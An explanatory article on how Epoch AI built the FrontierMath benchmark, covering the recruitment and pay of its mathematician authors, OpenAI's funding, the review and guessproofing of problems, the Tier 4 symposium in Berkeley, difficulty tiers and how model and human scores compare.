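# How FrontierMath Was Built: Elliot Glazer and Epoch AI on Authors, Review, Difficulty Tiers and Errors

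## Who built FrontierMath, and how its authors were recruited and paid

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies the course of AI development, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. OpenAI paid for most of the work. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, so a computer program can mark responses automatically. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty, from undergraduate mathematics in Tier 1 to research mathematics in Tier 4. Since a revision in June 2026, the set has held 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch has made only twelve of them public.

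Epoch wanted new problems partly because existing tests had become too easy to distinguish the best models. By late 2024 those models scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, two popular sets of school and competition problems. Published problems can also contaminate a model's training data. If a model has already seen a question and its answer, a correct response is poor evidence of reasoning. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* gives both reasons for a private benchmark. Early results supported the first reason. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the benchmark, that none of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

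Because the problems were kept private, outsiders could not read them and judge for themselves what a score meant. In early 2025 Elliot Glazer, who led the mathematical side of the project, questioned whether the privacy was worth "all the roundabout efforts" that Epoch had to make to explain the benchmark. He said he would be interested in other approaches for future projects. His remarks appear in *All of Elliot Glazer's Comments + Replies*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong.

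### Glazer's part in the project

Glazer is a set theorist who earned his doctorate at Harvard under Hugh Woodin. His research also covered formal systems, and he was particularly interested in the paradoxes that follow from the axiom of choice. He has also worked on the foundations of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical arguments line by line. Epoch hired him in September 2024, soon after he finished his doctorate, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

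Before Glazer arrived, Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software company GitHub, had funded a pilot, which Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges in a footnote. The pilot seems to have aimed lower than the finished benchmark. In the comments under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of January 2025, someone who had advised on the pilot recalled that Epoch was then focusing on problems at the level of mathematical olympiads. The adviser mainly recommended moving up to research level. Glazer also had little time to shape the first release, because the version of the benchmark that Epoch used for the November announcement is dated 22 October 2024, less than two months after he arrived.

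His role then grew. He co-wrote the announcement with two others, and by January 2025 he was signing himself "Epoch's lead mathematician" in a public exchange on Reddit about OpenAI's access to the problems. An employee of the European AI Office who had asked for his opinion called him the benchmark's main developer in a LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. That description comes from one acquaintance and fits Glazer's later work better than his earlier work. In the spring of 2025 he tested OpenAI's model o4-mini on the first three tiers, as Scientific American reported, and then turned to building Tier 4, for which he interviewed prospective authors himself.

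### The mathematicians

When Epoch announced FrontierMath, it credited over 60 mathematicians from leading institutions. Besiroglu and colleagues said the group included professors, Fields medalists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students. By the end of 2024, Epoch put the number of mathematicians at over 70.

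Epoch named few of these people in public. Its job advertisement, *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, mentions that Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, and Evan Chen had written questions for its benchmarks. Chen, who helps to mark the IMO, described the project in *FrontierMath* (2024), a post on his blog, where he writes as vEnhance. He noted that the organisers were strict about turning problems away, which mattered to authors whose pay depended on acceptance. Some of the people involved were much earlier in their careers. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, the web page for a later meeting, mentions two graduate students, Nikita Gladkov and Alexander Zimin, who took part in FrontierMath and had helped to find a counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture, a well-known claim in probability theory.

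The headcount covers "collaboration" in general, so it may include people who only reviewed problems. Epoch did not say how many problems each person wrote.

### What Epoch paid for the early problems

The fullest statement of terms is Epoch AI's advertisement for question writers, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*. It needs some care as evidence because it refers only to a "novel mathematical problem-solving benchmark", without naming FrontierMath, and the copy on the job board of Effective Altruism New Zealand, a charity-minded community group, is undated. Successful applicants were to report to Ege Erdil, a senior researcher at Epoch, and the advertisement does not mention Glazer.

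Several details nonetheless link the advertisement to FrontierMath and to 2024. Epoch mentioned a completed pilot in the advertisement, and FrontierMath had one. Epoch also told question writers to keep their work off Slack, Discord, Google Drive and any other service that might store it on someone else's servers. The January 2025 LessWrong post describes very similar rules for FrontierMath contractors, who had to avoid email and the online editors Overleaf and Colab. Another LessWrong post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, says FrontierMath's authors were paid around $300 to $1,000, the same range as in the advertisement. The link is therefore likely, though Epoch has not confirmed it.

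Epoch was looking for up to three authors, who could work full-time or part-time and remotely from almost anywhere. It asked for a doctorate in mathematics or proof of an equivalent background, some skill in Python, and experience with hard problems that need both mathematics and code. A strong record in competitions, or in writing questions for them, was a bonus. The job was temporary because Epoch expected to have enough questions within four to six months.

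Full-time authors would receive a flat $2,000 a month plus a payment for each question, from $300 for the easiest that met Epoch's criteria to $1,000 for the most difficult. Epoch expected each of them to contribute 30 to 100 questions over the project and, based on the pilot, to earn about $10,000 a month on average.

An author who delivered twelve questions in a month, four at the top rate of $1,000 and eight at $500, would earn $8,000 for them. The $500 rate is an assumption, because Epoch advertised only the highest and lowest rates. The flat payment of $2,000 would raise the month's income to $10,000, the average that Epoch forecast. To reach the same total, the author would need eight questions at the top rate or 27 at the lowest.

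Those two ways of working pay the same over a whole contract, since thirty questions at $1,000 and a hundred at $300 both come to $30,000. Including the flat payment, an author who takes four months earns $9,500 a month, a little under Epoch's forecast. An author who takes six months earns $7,000 a month.

These terms gave authors a financial interest in how Epoch rated their problems, since Epoch paid more than three times as much for a question at the top of the scale as for one at the bottom. Epoch said it would judge difficulty by standardised criteria, which authors would see before they signed. Authors also had to check one another's questions, for which Epoch offered no separate fee. Full-time authors had the $2,000 to cover their hours of review, but those paid only per question would have earned more by writing another question than by reviewing a colleague's.

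Few of the 60 or more mathematicians are likely to have worked full-time. OpenAI initially ordered 300 questions, which three authors could have produced by writing 100 each. If 60 people had split the order evenly, each would have written five questions and earned between $1,500 and $5,000 at the advertised rates. Epoch has not published how many questions each person wrote, but the split was probably very uneven, with a few contractors writing many questions and a long list of academics sending in one or two.

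The job advertisement that mentions Tao and Chen was for a project that is easy to confuse with FrontierMath, but which Epoch described as separate from its "recently-announced FrontierMath benchmark". Epoch offered a senior mathematician $200,000 a year, for about seven months, to oversee the writing of about 1,000 problems, starting at high-school competition level. The salary and number of problems therefore don't indicate what FrontierMath cost.

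### Recruiting authors for Tier 4

By April 2025 o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems in the first three tiers. OpenAI had by then commissioned a harder set that only active researchers could write, and they proved difficult to recruit. Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, described the process in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, a guest post on a Columbia University mathematics blog. According to Asok (2025), Epoch approached mathematicians through various channels early in the year and promised money for a problem of a particular type. Many had never heard of the sender and dismissed the offer as not credible, while others did not care about the money. The offers came up in conversation at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large American conference held that January in Seattle. Asok attributed some of the scepticism there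 to a difference in culture, because pure mathematicians do not usually think of a problem as something to deliver for a fee.

Scientific American reported that an author would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, seven and a half times the top rate in the earlier advertisement. This figure rests on the magazine's report, because Asok mentioned only "some amount of money" and Epoch gave no figure on its pages for the Tier 4 meeting. Epoch had previously paid according to its own criteria of difficulty, whereas a Tier 4 author had to write a problem that a particular model could not solve. This test is more objective, but a model will also appear to fail when its answer is right and the author's is wrong, which only a separate check of the mathematics can detect.

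Progress was slow, so Epoch held the FrontierMath Symposium in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025, where participants finished the last of the Tier 4 problems. Epoch advertised it on Twitter and other social media and also wrote to mathematicians directly. Glazer interviewed some applicants, who also had to produce a prospective problem. Epoch told those it accepted to prepare a problem in advance that used a technique from their own research. Asok reported that Epoch covered travel and lodging and paid each participant a $1,500 stipend. There was also an award for the best problem, to be judged by five professors: Sergei Gukov, Paata Ivanisvili, Ken Ono, Igor Pak and Ravi Vakil.

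Scientific American and Asok gave somewhat different accounts of who attended the meeting and on what terms. The magazine described a clandestine gathering of thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, some from as far away as the United Kingdom. It also reported that Tier 4 authors had signed a nondisclosure agreement requiring them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. Asok disputed how secret the meeting was. He wrote that attendance was by invitation, but that the nondisclosure agreement covered only information about the problems. He added that the vast majority of participants came from California and many already knew one another. His description of the terms is probably more reliable, because he worked with the models alongside the other participants and drew on comments from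 several mathematicians, including Vakil. The magazine's main source, Ono, was a judge at the event and a freelance consultant to Epoch.

Asok also pointed out that the meeting attracted people already interested in AI, whom he called "a rather thin cross-section of mathematicians". The same may be true of Tier 4's authors in general, since many of their colleagues had ignored Epoch's messages.

### What the authors knew about OpenAI

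OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. It has their statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch withholds so that it can test OpenAI's models independently. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 and a score of 25% on the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong that nobody had actively told the mathematicians where the money came from. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply, as Fortune (2025) reported. He explained that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems; one contributor answered that even a written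 promise would be little comfort, since it was unclear how anyone could check it. But Epoch AI later conceded that the agreement had left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that many had not known. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), by its director Jaime Sevilla, says that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's role only to contributors who explicitly asked. Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to make sponsorship public from the outset. Sevilla also promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them. Tier 4 was already under way, and its terms stayed closer to the original ones. Epoch named OpenAI as the funder on the symposium's website, and OpenAI received 28 of the original 48 private problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's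 *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Ownership changed with a later collection of unsolved research problems, which Epoch AI owns outright. Any company can buy access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, though so far only OpenAI has done so.

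## How a problem was written, checked and accepted

In their announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues listed what Epoch required of each problem an author submitted. The problem had to be new and unpublished. It needed an answer that a computer could check, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression written with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver had less than a 1% chance of getting the answer right without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem against these requirements.

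### New problems and old methods

A problem can be new and still need only a familiar method. In Epoch AI's recorded conversation *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said this is likely because people who write benchmark problems are busy and write something they already know how to do. An author may have an unpublished technique, but that advantage lasts only until the paper comes out and enters a model's training data.

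Litt also described problems that look harder than they are. Sometimes the solver only has to put numbers into a formula from a specialised paper. A person might need years of study to understand the paper, while a model that already has the background can read it and do the calculation.

Greg Burnham, the Epoch researcher interviewing Litt, mentioned an exception, a Tier 4 author who started without a problem in mind and spent two weeks exploring a set of techniques until he found one. Litt thought this kind of effort probably produced better problems. He warned, though, that authors who set out to write a hard problem often write one that is hard for them but may be easy for an expert in the field.

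### What the verification script checks

Chen compared FrontierMath's requirements for problems with those of the IMO. A good olympiad problem requires insight, involves little calculation and assumes no specialised knowledge, because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath's organisers kept the requirement for insight but dropped the other two, because an AI system can run code and draw on a large body of reference material.

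According to Chen, this is also why FrontierMath can use short answers. When an olympiad problem has a short answer, contestants can often guess it easily, and the difficulty lies in the proof, which human markers have to read. If the solver has a computer, an author can instead ask for a number that the solver can't compute without understanding the problem well enough to write an efficient program. Chen conceded that this was not a perfect replacement for a proof.

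To answer a problem, a model submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns an object of the type named in the question. Epoch AI allows the function 30 seconds to run. A short verification script attached to the problem then compares the result with the author's reference answer, and the model gets one point or none.

With whole numbers, the script only has to test whether two values are equal. Symbolic answers need more care because the same number can be written in different ways. If the reference answer is 1 + √2 and a model submits √(3 + 2√2), the model is right, because (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2, but a script that compared the two expressions character by character would mark it wrong. A script can also contain an ordinary mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch traced a fault in its Tier 4 scores to the grader for one problem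 and corrected the scores by regrading the models' old answers.

A correct script does not show how a model reached its answer. Epoch asks models to explain their reasoning before they submit, but the explanation does not affect the score. A model can therefore get the point after making two errors that cancel out, or get nothing for a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

David Matolcsi, who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought the format also affected the kind of problem that authors could write. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems resembled those of the AIME, an American school contest with whole-number answers. In AIME problems, he thought, the main idea was usually obvious to a practised contestant, and the hard part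 was calculating correctly under time pressure. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests, yet did worse on proof problems than he had in ninth grade.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Matolcsi was using the public version of o3-mini. Glazer replied that nobody outside OpenAI could get that level of performance from the model, and that it had scored 11% in Epoch's own test. Matolcsi acknowledged the difference but kept his main objection, that he could not tell what a score of 32% meant without seeing the problems.

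### Why a large answer is not enough

Since the script checks only the answer, authors had to make sure that a solver could not reach it by a shortcut. Making the answer a large number helps, but some large numbers are easy to find.

A hypothetical problem might ask for the sum of the first 1,000,003 odd numbers. Someone choosing a thirteen-digit number at random would have about one chance in nine trillion of guessing the answer, 1,000,006,000,009. But the first odd number is 1, the first two add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. A solver who notices that these are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can square 1,000,003 and be right without knowing why the pattern holds. A computer could also add up the numbers in less than a second.

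Some patterns hold for small cases and then fail. If points are marked on a circle and every pair is joined with a straight line, two points divide the inside into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. Six points give at most 31 regions, rather than the 32 that doubling would give. With 100 points the maximum is 3,926,176, but a solver who relied on doubling would submit a thirty-digit number. A problem of this kind is harder to guess, although a patient solver could count a few more cases and find the correct formula. Epoch could not have used this one because it is famous.

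Epoch told reviewers to look for such weaknesses. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the reviewers checked that shortcuts and pattern matching would not generally let a solver avoid the mathematics. The word "generally" allows for exceptions. The 1% limit must often have been a matter of judgement, because a reviewer can calculate the odds of a blind guess but not the odds that somebody will notice a pattern.

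Even a 1% chance of guessing an answer could matter when scores were very low. A solver who guessed correctly at that rate on 300 problems would expect three correct answers, or a score of 1%, and in November 2024 no model scored above 2%. Most answers were presumably far harder to guess than the limit required, but repeated attempts raise the odds. With eight independent guesses at 1% each, the chance that at least one is right is nearly 8%, and o3-mini had eight tries for one of the scores Matolcsi discussed, 20%.

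Contributors had different impressions of how well the rule worked. Chen wrote that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers a solver might get by "engineer's induction", a joking name for trusting a pattern after checking a few cases. Another contributor, whom Matolcsi's post identifies only as Olli, thought some problems were much easier to guess than others. Olli had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint while writing, but noted that Litt had admitted to not fully taking in the requirement. Both may be right, since strict organisers can still miss a pattern in a field they don't know well.

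### Peer review

After an author wrote a problem, its solution and any code, other expert mathematicians checked that the answer was correct and the wording unambiguous, and assessed the author's difficulty ratings. Epoch AI expected question writers who reviewed one another's work to check its originality too. Writers were supposed to talk to one another to avoid submitting nearly identical problems, and could work as a team if that led to better ones.

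Peer review was the main chance for a second person to examine the reasoning behind an answer and catch an author's mistake. Epoch said that a typical problem would take a specialist hours or even days to solve, so a reviewer solving it from scratch would have needed about as long. Reading the author's solution and running the code would have been much quicker, but a reader who follows someone else's argument can easily repeat its mistakes. Few people were qualified to check the most specialised problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who looked at some of the research-level problems for Epoch, said that they were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Epoch also arranged second reviews for a random sample of problems, to estimate how many errors had got through.

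### Keeping the problems secret

Epoch's secrecy rules barred authors and reviewers from exchanging any of this material over services such as Slack and Google Drive and, for Tier 4, over anything except Signal, according to Scientific American. But Epoch could not keep the Tier 4 problems off outside servers entirely, because authors had to test whether a model could solve them. At the Berkeley meeting they used a version of ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The risk was perhaps smaller on those servers than on others, since OpenAI was paying for the problems and would receive most of them anyway.

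Secrecy also made the results hard to explain, so Glazer came to doubt that it was worthwhile. In the same LessWrong discussion, he described some of Epoch's efforts to compensate for it. He was surveying authors for their opinions of a model's reasoning on their problems, and Epoch planned to publish some of their comments. Epoch was also organising a competition to find out how well people would do.

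About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts competed at MIT in eight teams, with four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. Epoch had to drop another problem because its author was competing. The average team solved 19%, while o4-mini solved 22%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. No team had experts in all the fields, and the 23 problems were a different mix from the full benchmark, so Epoch could only estimate that a fair human score on the whole set was probably between 30% and 50%.

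Glazer suggested another approach for future projects, in which Epoch would collect about thirty new problems in a month, test all the models immediately and then publish the problems, much as the IMO does after each contest. Models would have no chance to train on the problems before the test, and everyone could see afterwards which problems the models had solved. But authors would have to keep producing new problems. Matolcsi replied that he liked the idea but doubted that anyone could regularly assemble good problems with numerical answers. He preferred to take proof problems from existing monthly competitions and have experienced markers grade a one-page solution from each model. Markers could then judge the reasoning, but they would have to read every solution.

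Publishing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will study it. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems had been online for four months when Matolcsi took about five minutes to find a faulty formula in it. Apparently nobody had reported the error before him.

### The Berkeley symposium, step by step

For most of the benchmark, authors worked on their own and sent in their problems. At the May 2025 symposium, participants wrote and tested problems in a weekend, and several of them later described the event.

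Participants worked from drafts they had prepared in advance and a list of criteria, which Asok reproduced. The first two criteria repeated the earlier rules on checkable answers and guessing. Under another, an author whose problem needed heavy calculation had to supply scripts that found the answer from standard knowledge of the field and together ran in less than an hour on ordinary hardware.

These solution scripts have to find the answer, while the verification script only checks it. A script that finished within the one-hour limit showed that the calculation was feasible, but not that a model could carry it out in the same way. In Epoch's tests, each piece of code that a model runs must finish within 30 seconds, and nothing stays in memory between runs. The model would have to split an hour's calculation into at least 120 pieces and copy intermediate results from one to the next, so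 it would benefit greatly from a faster method.

The organisers grouped the participants by field: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. Scientific American reported thirty people in groups of six, which makes five groups and fits the five fields Asok listed. Epoch AI had chosen one judge for each field.

Participants spent most of the first day trying the drafts on models. Few knew in advance which problems would be easy for a model. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview recorded during the meeting, Ono said that Glazer had informally tested this by asking the group to predict which problems had been hard to solve, and they were "not very good at that". The organisers encouraged participants to think of the model as an opponent, but Ono noticed that after five or six hours many had begun to see it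 as a possible collaborator in their own research.

The participants also read the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. Asok reported that the models searched the web and found relevant papers, but that their success depended on the wording. In algebraic geometry, a model could respond differently when an author restated a problem about varieties (geometric shapes defined by equations) in terms of commutative rings. Specialists move between the two descriptions fairly easily. In topology, the models could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. In combinatorics, they applied standard methods well but got stuck when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity, even if the participants gave them the relevant papers or the correct first steps.

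The traces showed that a model had sometimes reached the correct answer by solving a much simpler, related problem that happened to have the same answer. Asok compared this to an exam candidate who gets "the right answer for the wrong reason" and would fail. The verification script would have given the model a point. Reading the traces let authors find the shortcut and remove it, which they could not have done from the final answers alone.

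Scientific American gave a more dramatic account of what the models could do. Its main example was a problem Ono gave to o4-mini on the Saturday. Ono said experts would recognise it as an open question in number theory, suitable for a doctoral student. The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version of the problem and produced a correct solution about ten minutes after starting. Ono called this kind of reasoning frightening.

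The label "open question" fits poorly with the purpose of the weekend. The magazine itself reported that participants were devising problems they could solve, and the criteria required an answer that Epoch could check. Asok wrote that most participants did not think of the task as producing research problems. In research, a mathematician often doesn't know whether a problem has a solution, and knowing that it does can make a great difference. Many participants said that even if a model solved one of their problems, they would not regard that as real understanding.

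Asok also questioned reports that models were faster or better than mathematicians, and pointed out that a calculator is faster at addition. He was impressed by the models' literature searches and some of their mathematics, but warned that a fluent answer can "look about right" to someone who does not read it closely. Scientific American's account partly agrees with his. It quoted Yang Hui He, a mathematician in London, who said that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it stated everything so confidently. Asok thought the same effect might have influenced the participants, especially as stories of solved problems spread from group to group.

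Asok disputed that the meeting was secret and wrote that the organisers had limited attendance to encourage open discussion. Epoch had put the date, the city and the judges' names on a public web page.

Once they had seen which drafts survived, participants worked with colleagues in their field to strengthen them. The organisers repeatedly told them to aim for problems that even future models would find difficult, which was hard to judge. If a model seemed close to a solution in its trace, authors feared that the next model would solve the problem. A failed attempt was not conclusive either, because, as Ono observed, a model can respond to the same question in five completely different ways on five attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five attempts in a row.

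The groups eventually settled on problems they thought were hard enough, and Scientific American reported that the model could not solve ten of them. Epoch AI had planned for the judges to assess the problems in their own fields, including those that authors had written before the meeting, and to comment on the rigour and variety of the whole set. The judges were also to choose the best problem based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to resist AI. Ono hoped models would score zero on the new problems for quite some time, though he doubted this would last until 2030. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November, solved 19% of the private Tier 4 problems.

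## How difficulty was rated and sorted into tiers

FrontierMath's difficulty ratings measure human effort, although authors at Berkeley could gauge a draft's difficulty by giving it to a model. Glazer explained the ratings in a Twitter thread in December 2024, and Steve Newman quoted parts of it in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*.

Each problem has three ratings. Background is the level of mathematics a solver needs to know, from what an advanced school student has learned to specialities that most graduate students never reach. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas. Execution is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer. These ratings match the three qualities Chen had used a month earlier to compare FrontierMath with the IMO, though he did not measure any of them in hours.

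Epoch needed more than a single figure for time because two problems can each take an expert about ten hours but be difficult in different ways. One hypothetical problem is a counting puzzle that a good school student can understand. An expert spends nine hours looking for a way to match the arrangements in the puzzle with simpler objects, then counts those objects in an hour. Another hypothetical problem is to find how many solutions a set of equations has in a finite number system. It requires graduate algebra, but the expert sees within an hour which theorem applies and spends the next nine working through separate cases.

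Both problems take ten hours. The puzzle rates nine for creativity and one for execution, and the algebra problem has the opposite ratings. A patient solver with few ideas might finish the algebra but never get started on the puzzle. A careless solver would have more trouble with the algebra. If it takes 40 steps and the solver gets each one right 99% of the time, the final answer will be right only about two-thirds of the time.

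Newman thought that models already had the background knowledge and were good at long calculations, which left creativity as the main obstacle. But a model can sometimes calculate more instead of being creative. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives an example from a school competition, which asks for a point where the parabola y = x² − 4 crosses its own image after a 60° rotation around the origin. A clever contestant notices that, because the parabola is symmetrical, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in a certain line. The crossing point lies on that line, so the contestant only has to solve a quadratic equation. Models instead worked out the equation of the rotated curve, combined it with the original and solved the resulting quartic. An author who had the reflection in mind would overestimate how much insight the problem required.

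### From three tiers to four

In December 2024 the benchmark had three tiers. According to a footnote in *o3*, a forum post about OpenAI's new model, about 25% of the problems were in Tier 1, at the level of the IMO or undergraduate mathematics. Another 50% were in Tier 2, at the level of graduate work or doctoral qualifying exams. The remaining 25%, in Tier 3, were problems for an early-career researcher. The poster had first assumed that most of the problems were harder, and added these figures in an update.

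These proportions applied to the version of 26 November 2024, which had 180 problems, or roughly 45, 90 and 45 in the three tiers. By 28 February 2025 the split had changed to 20%, 40% and 40%, as Epoch AI noted when it published the results of its human competition. For a set of 300, that means about 60, 120 and 120. Unless Epoch moved older problems between tiers, Tier 3 had more than doubled while the other two had each grown by a third.

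Epoch also changed how it described Tier 3. In its report on the competition, it still called the tier roughly research level. On a later page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it described the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to "exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student", and only Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The two descriptions of Tier 3 are similar, since an advanced doctoral student is already an early researcher, but someone who read in 2024 that a model had solved "research" problems would probably have imagined harder ones.

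Epoch AI added Tier 4 because models were getting through the first three tiers. Scientific American described the new set as one that would challenge even an academic mathematician. Epoch wanted to use it to measure progress towards "autonomous research capability". Epoch published two of the 50 problems and kept the other 48 for testing.

Tier 4 proved harder than Tiers 1 to 3, though the gap narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*, which left almost no room for the tier to distinguish stronger models.

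### Which problems the models solved

If the tiers reflect difficulty for models, models should solve fewer problems in the higher tiers. Glazer gave some early evidence in his December thread. Of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3.

These are shares of the solved problems, not success rates. Tier 2 has the largest share only because it had twice as many problems as either of the other tiers. Dividing each share by the number of problems in its tier makes the tiers comparable.

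| Tier | Share of all problems | Share of solved problems | Solved share divided by tier share | Success rate if models solved 10% overall | Success rate if models solved 25% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 16% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 | 4% | 10% |

Models were therefore four times as likely to solve a problem in Tier 1 as one in Tier 3. The true gap in mathematical ability was probably wider. Glazer wrote that most of the Tier 3 "solutions", and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts" rather than real understanding. If more than half of the Tier 3 solutions were shortcuts and those in Tier 1 were genuine, counting only genuine solutions raises the ratio above eight to one.

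Newman asked Glazer what he meant by shortcuts but had received no reply when he wrote his post. He guessed that o3 had not needed much creativity. He thought perhaps a quarter of the problems were easier than their authors intended for a solver that knew a vast number of facts and tricks and could make 1,000 attempts. The reviewers, whose job included making the problems guessproof, had not caught the shortcuts.

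Results from early 2025 were less consistent. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems in the test where it scored 32% overall, so the hardest tier was barely harder for the model than the rest. If a quarter of the problems were still in Tier 3, that tier accounted for about 22% of the problems o3-mini solved, twice the share in Glazer's thread. But when Epoch ran o3-mini at a lower setting, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Matolcsi guessed from OpenAI's figures that each tier had a similar proportion of problems that needed few ideas. That could happen if problems were placed in Tier 3 mainly because of the background they required, which a model might already have.

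Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) combined more than 120 runs by various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Solve rates were higher in the lower tiers, as Epoch expected. Background mattered for models too. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch thought the search tool was the likely reason, because some problems require adapting rather obscure results.

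### Glazer's olympiad prediction

Glazer expected too much of o3 after OpenAI announced that it had scored 25%. Matolcsi, who asked him about the score the next day, recalled that Glazer was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal. His prediction was understandable because the easiest tier, a quarter of the benchmark, was set at the level of olympiad problems, and o3 appeared to have solved much harder ones.

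Glazer's figures were a reason for more caution. If his shares also held for o3, its score of 25% meant it had solved about 40% of the Tier 1 problems. By comparison, the AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 83% there, and they had to write proofs.

In March 2025 Glazer said that OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or lower and the other of 25% or higher. He did not know what the higher scores meant, and suggested that OpenAI might have used extreme amounts of computing, extra tools or a majority vote among many answers. He was fairly sure that the public version of o3-mini, which had fallen well short of OpenAI's higher score in Epoch's own test, could not score extremely well on the IMO. Epoch tested the released version of o3 that April, and it also fell short of the 25% that OpenAI had claimed, according to TechRepublic's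 *OpenAI’s o3*.

The change in the mix of tiers may explain a little of the difference. A model that solved 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 25% with the November proportions but 22% with the February ones. The rest would have to come from other factors, such as the amount of computing used or differences between problems within a tier.

The higher scores may reflect more than luck. Glazer found in the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run that the model used the extra time to challenge its own reasoning. It was fairly good at catching its errors and backtracking until it found an approach it was confident in. He planned to revise his IMO predictions as a result.

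Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, seven months after Glazer's prediction. Publicly available models were well behind. In MathArena's independent tests, Grok 4 scored only 12% on the same problems, or 21% with a better prompt. The first five of the six problems were also unusually easy for the IMO, according to expert ratings that Epoch cited. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that AI systems had already been performing at about this level before the contest. The medals are therefore weak evidence of whether FrontierMath's tiers were right.

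### The human competition

Epoch also gave some of the problems to people, at the MIT competition on 30 March 2025. The advertisement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, offered $150 per participant and a $10,000 prize pool. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the event. Epoch AI later listed prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams, a total of $2,200. If each member of a team of four or five received the full amount, the total would be $8,800 to $11,000, close to the advertised pool.

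Participants needed a doctorate, a very strong undergraduate competition record or similar evidence of ability. They could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Seven of the 23 problems were "general", four from Tier 1 and three from Tier 2. The other 16 were "advanced" Tier 3 problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch chose problems that needed little background or suited the experts taking part, because it wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one point for each general problem, and a bonus point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem.

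The teams each solved three to six problems, for scores of 13% to 26%, and together they solved eight. These included all five problems that o4-mini solved. In a preliminary test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. People and models therefore seem to have found some of the same problems easier, even if they solved them in different ways.

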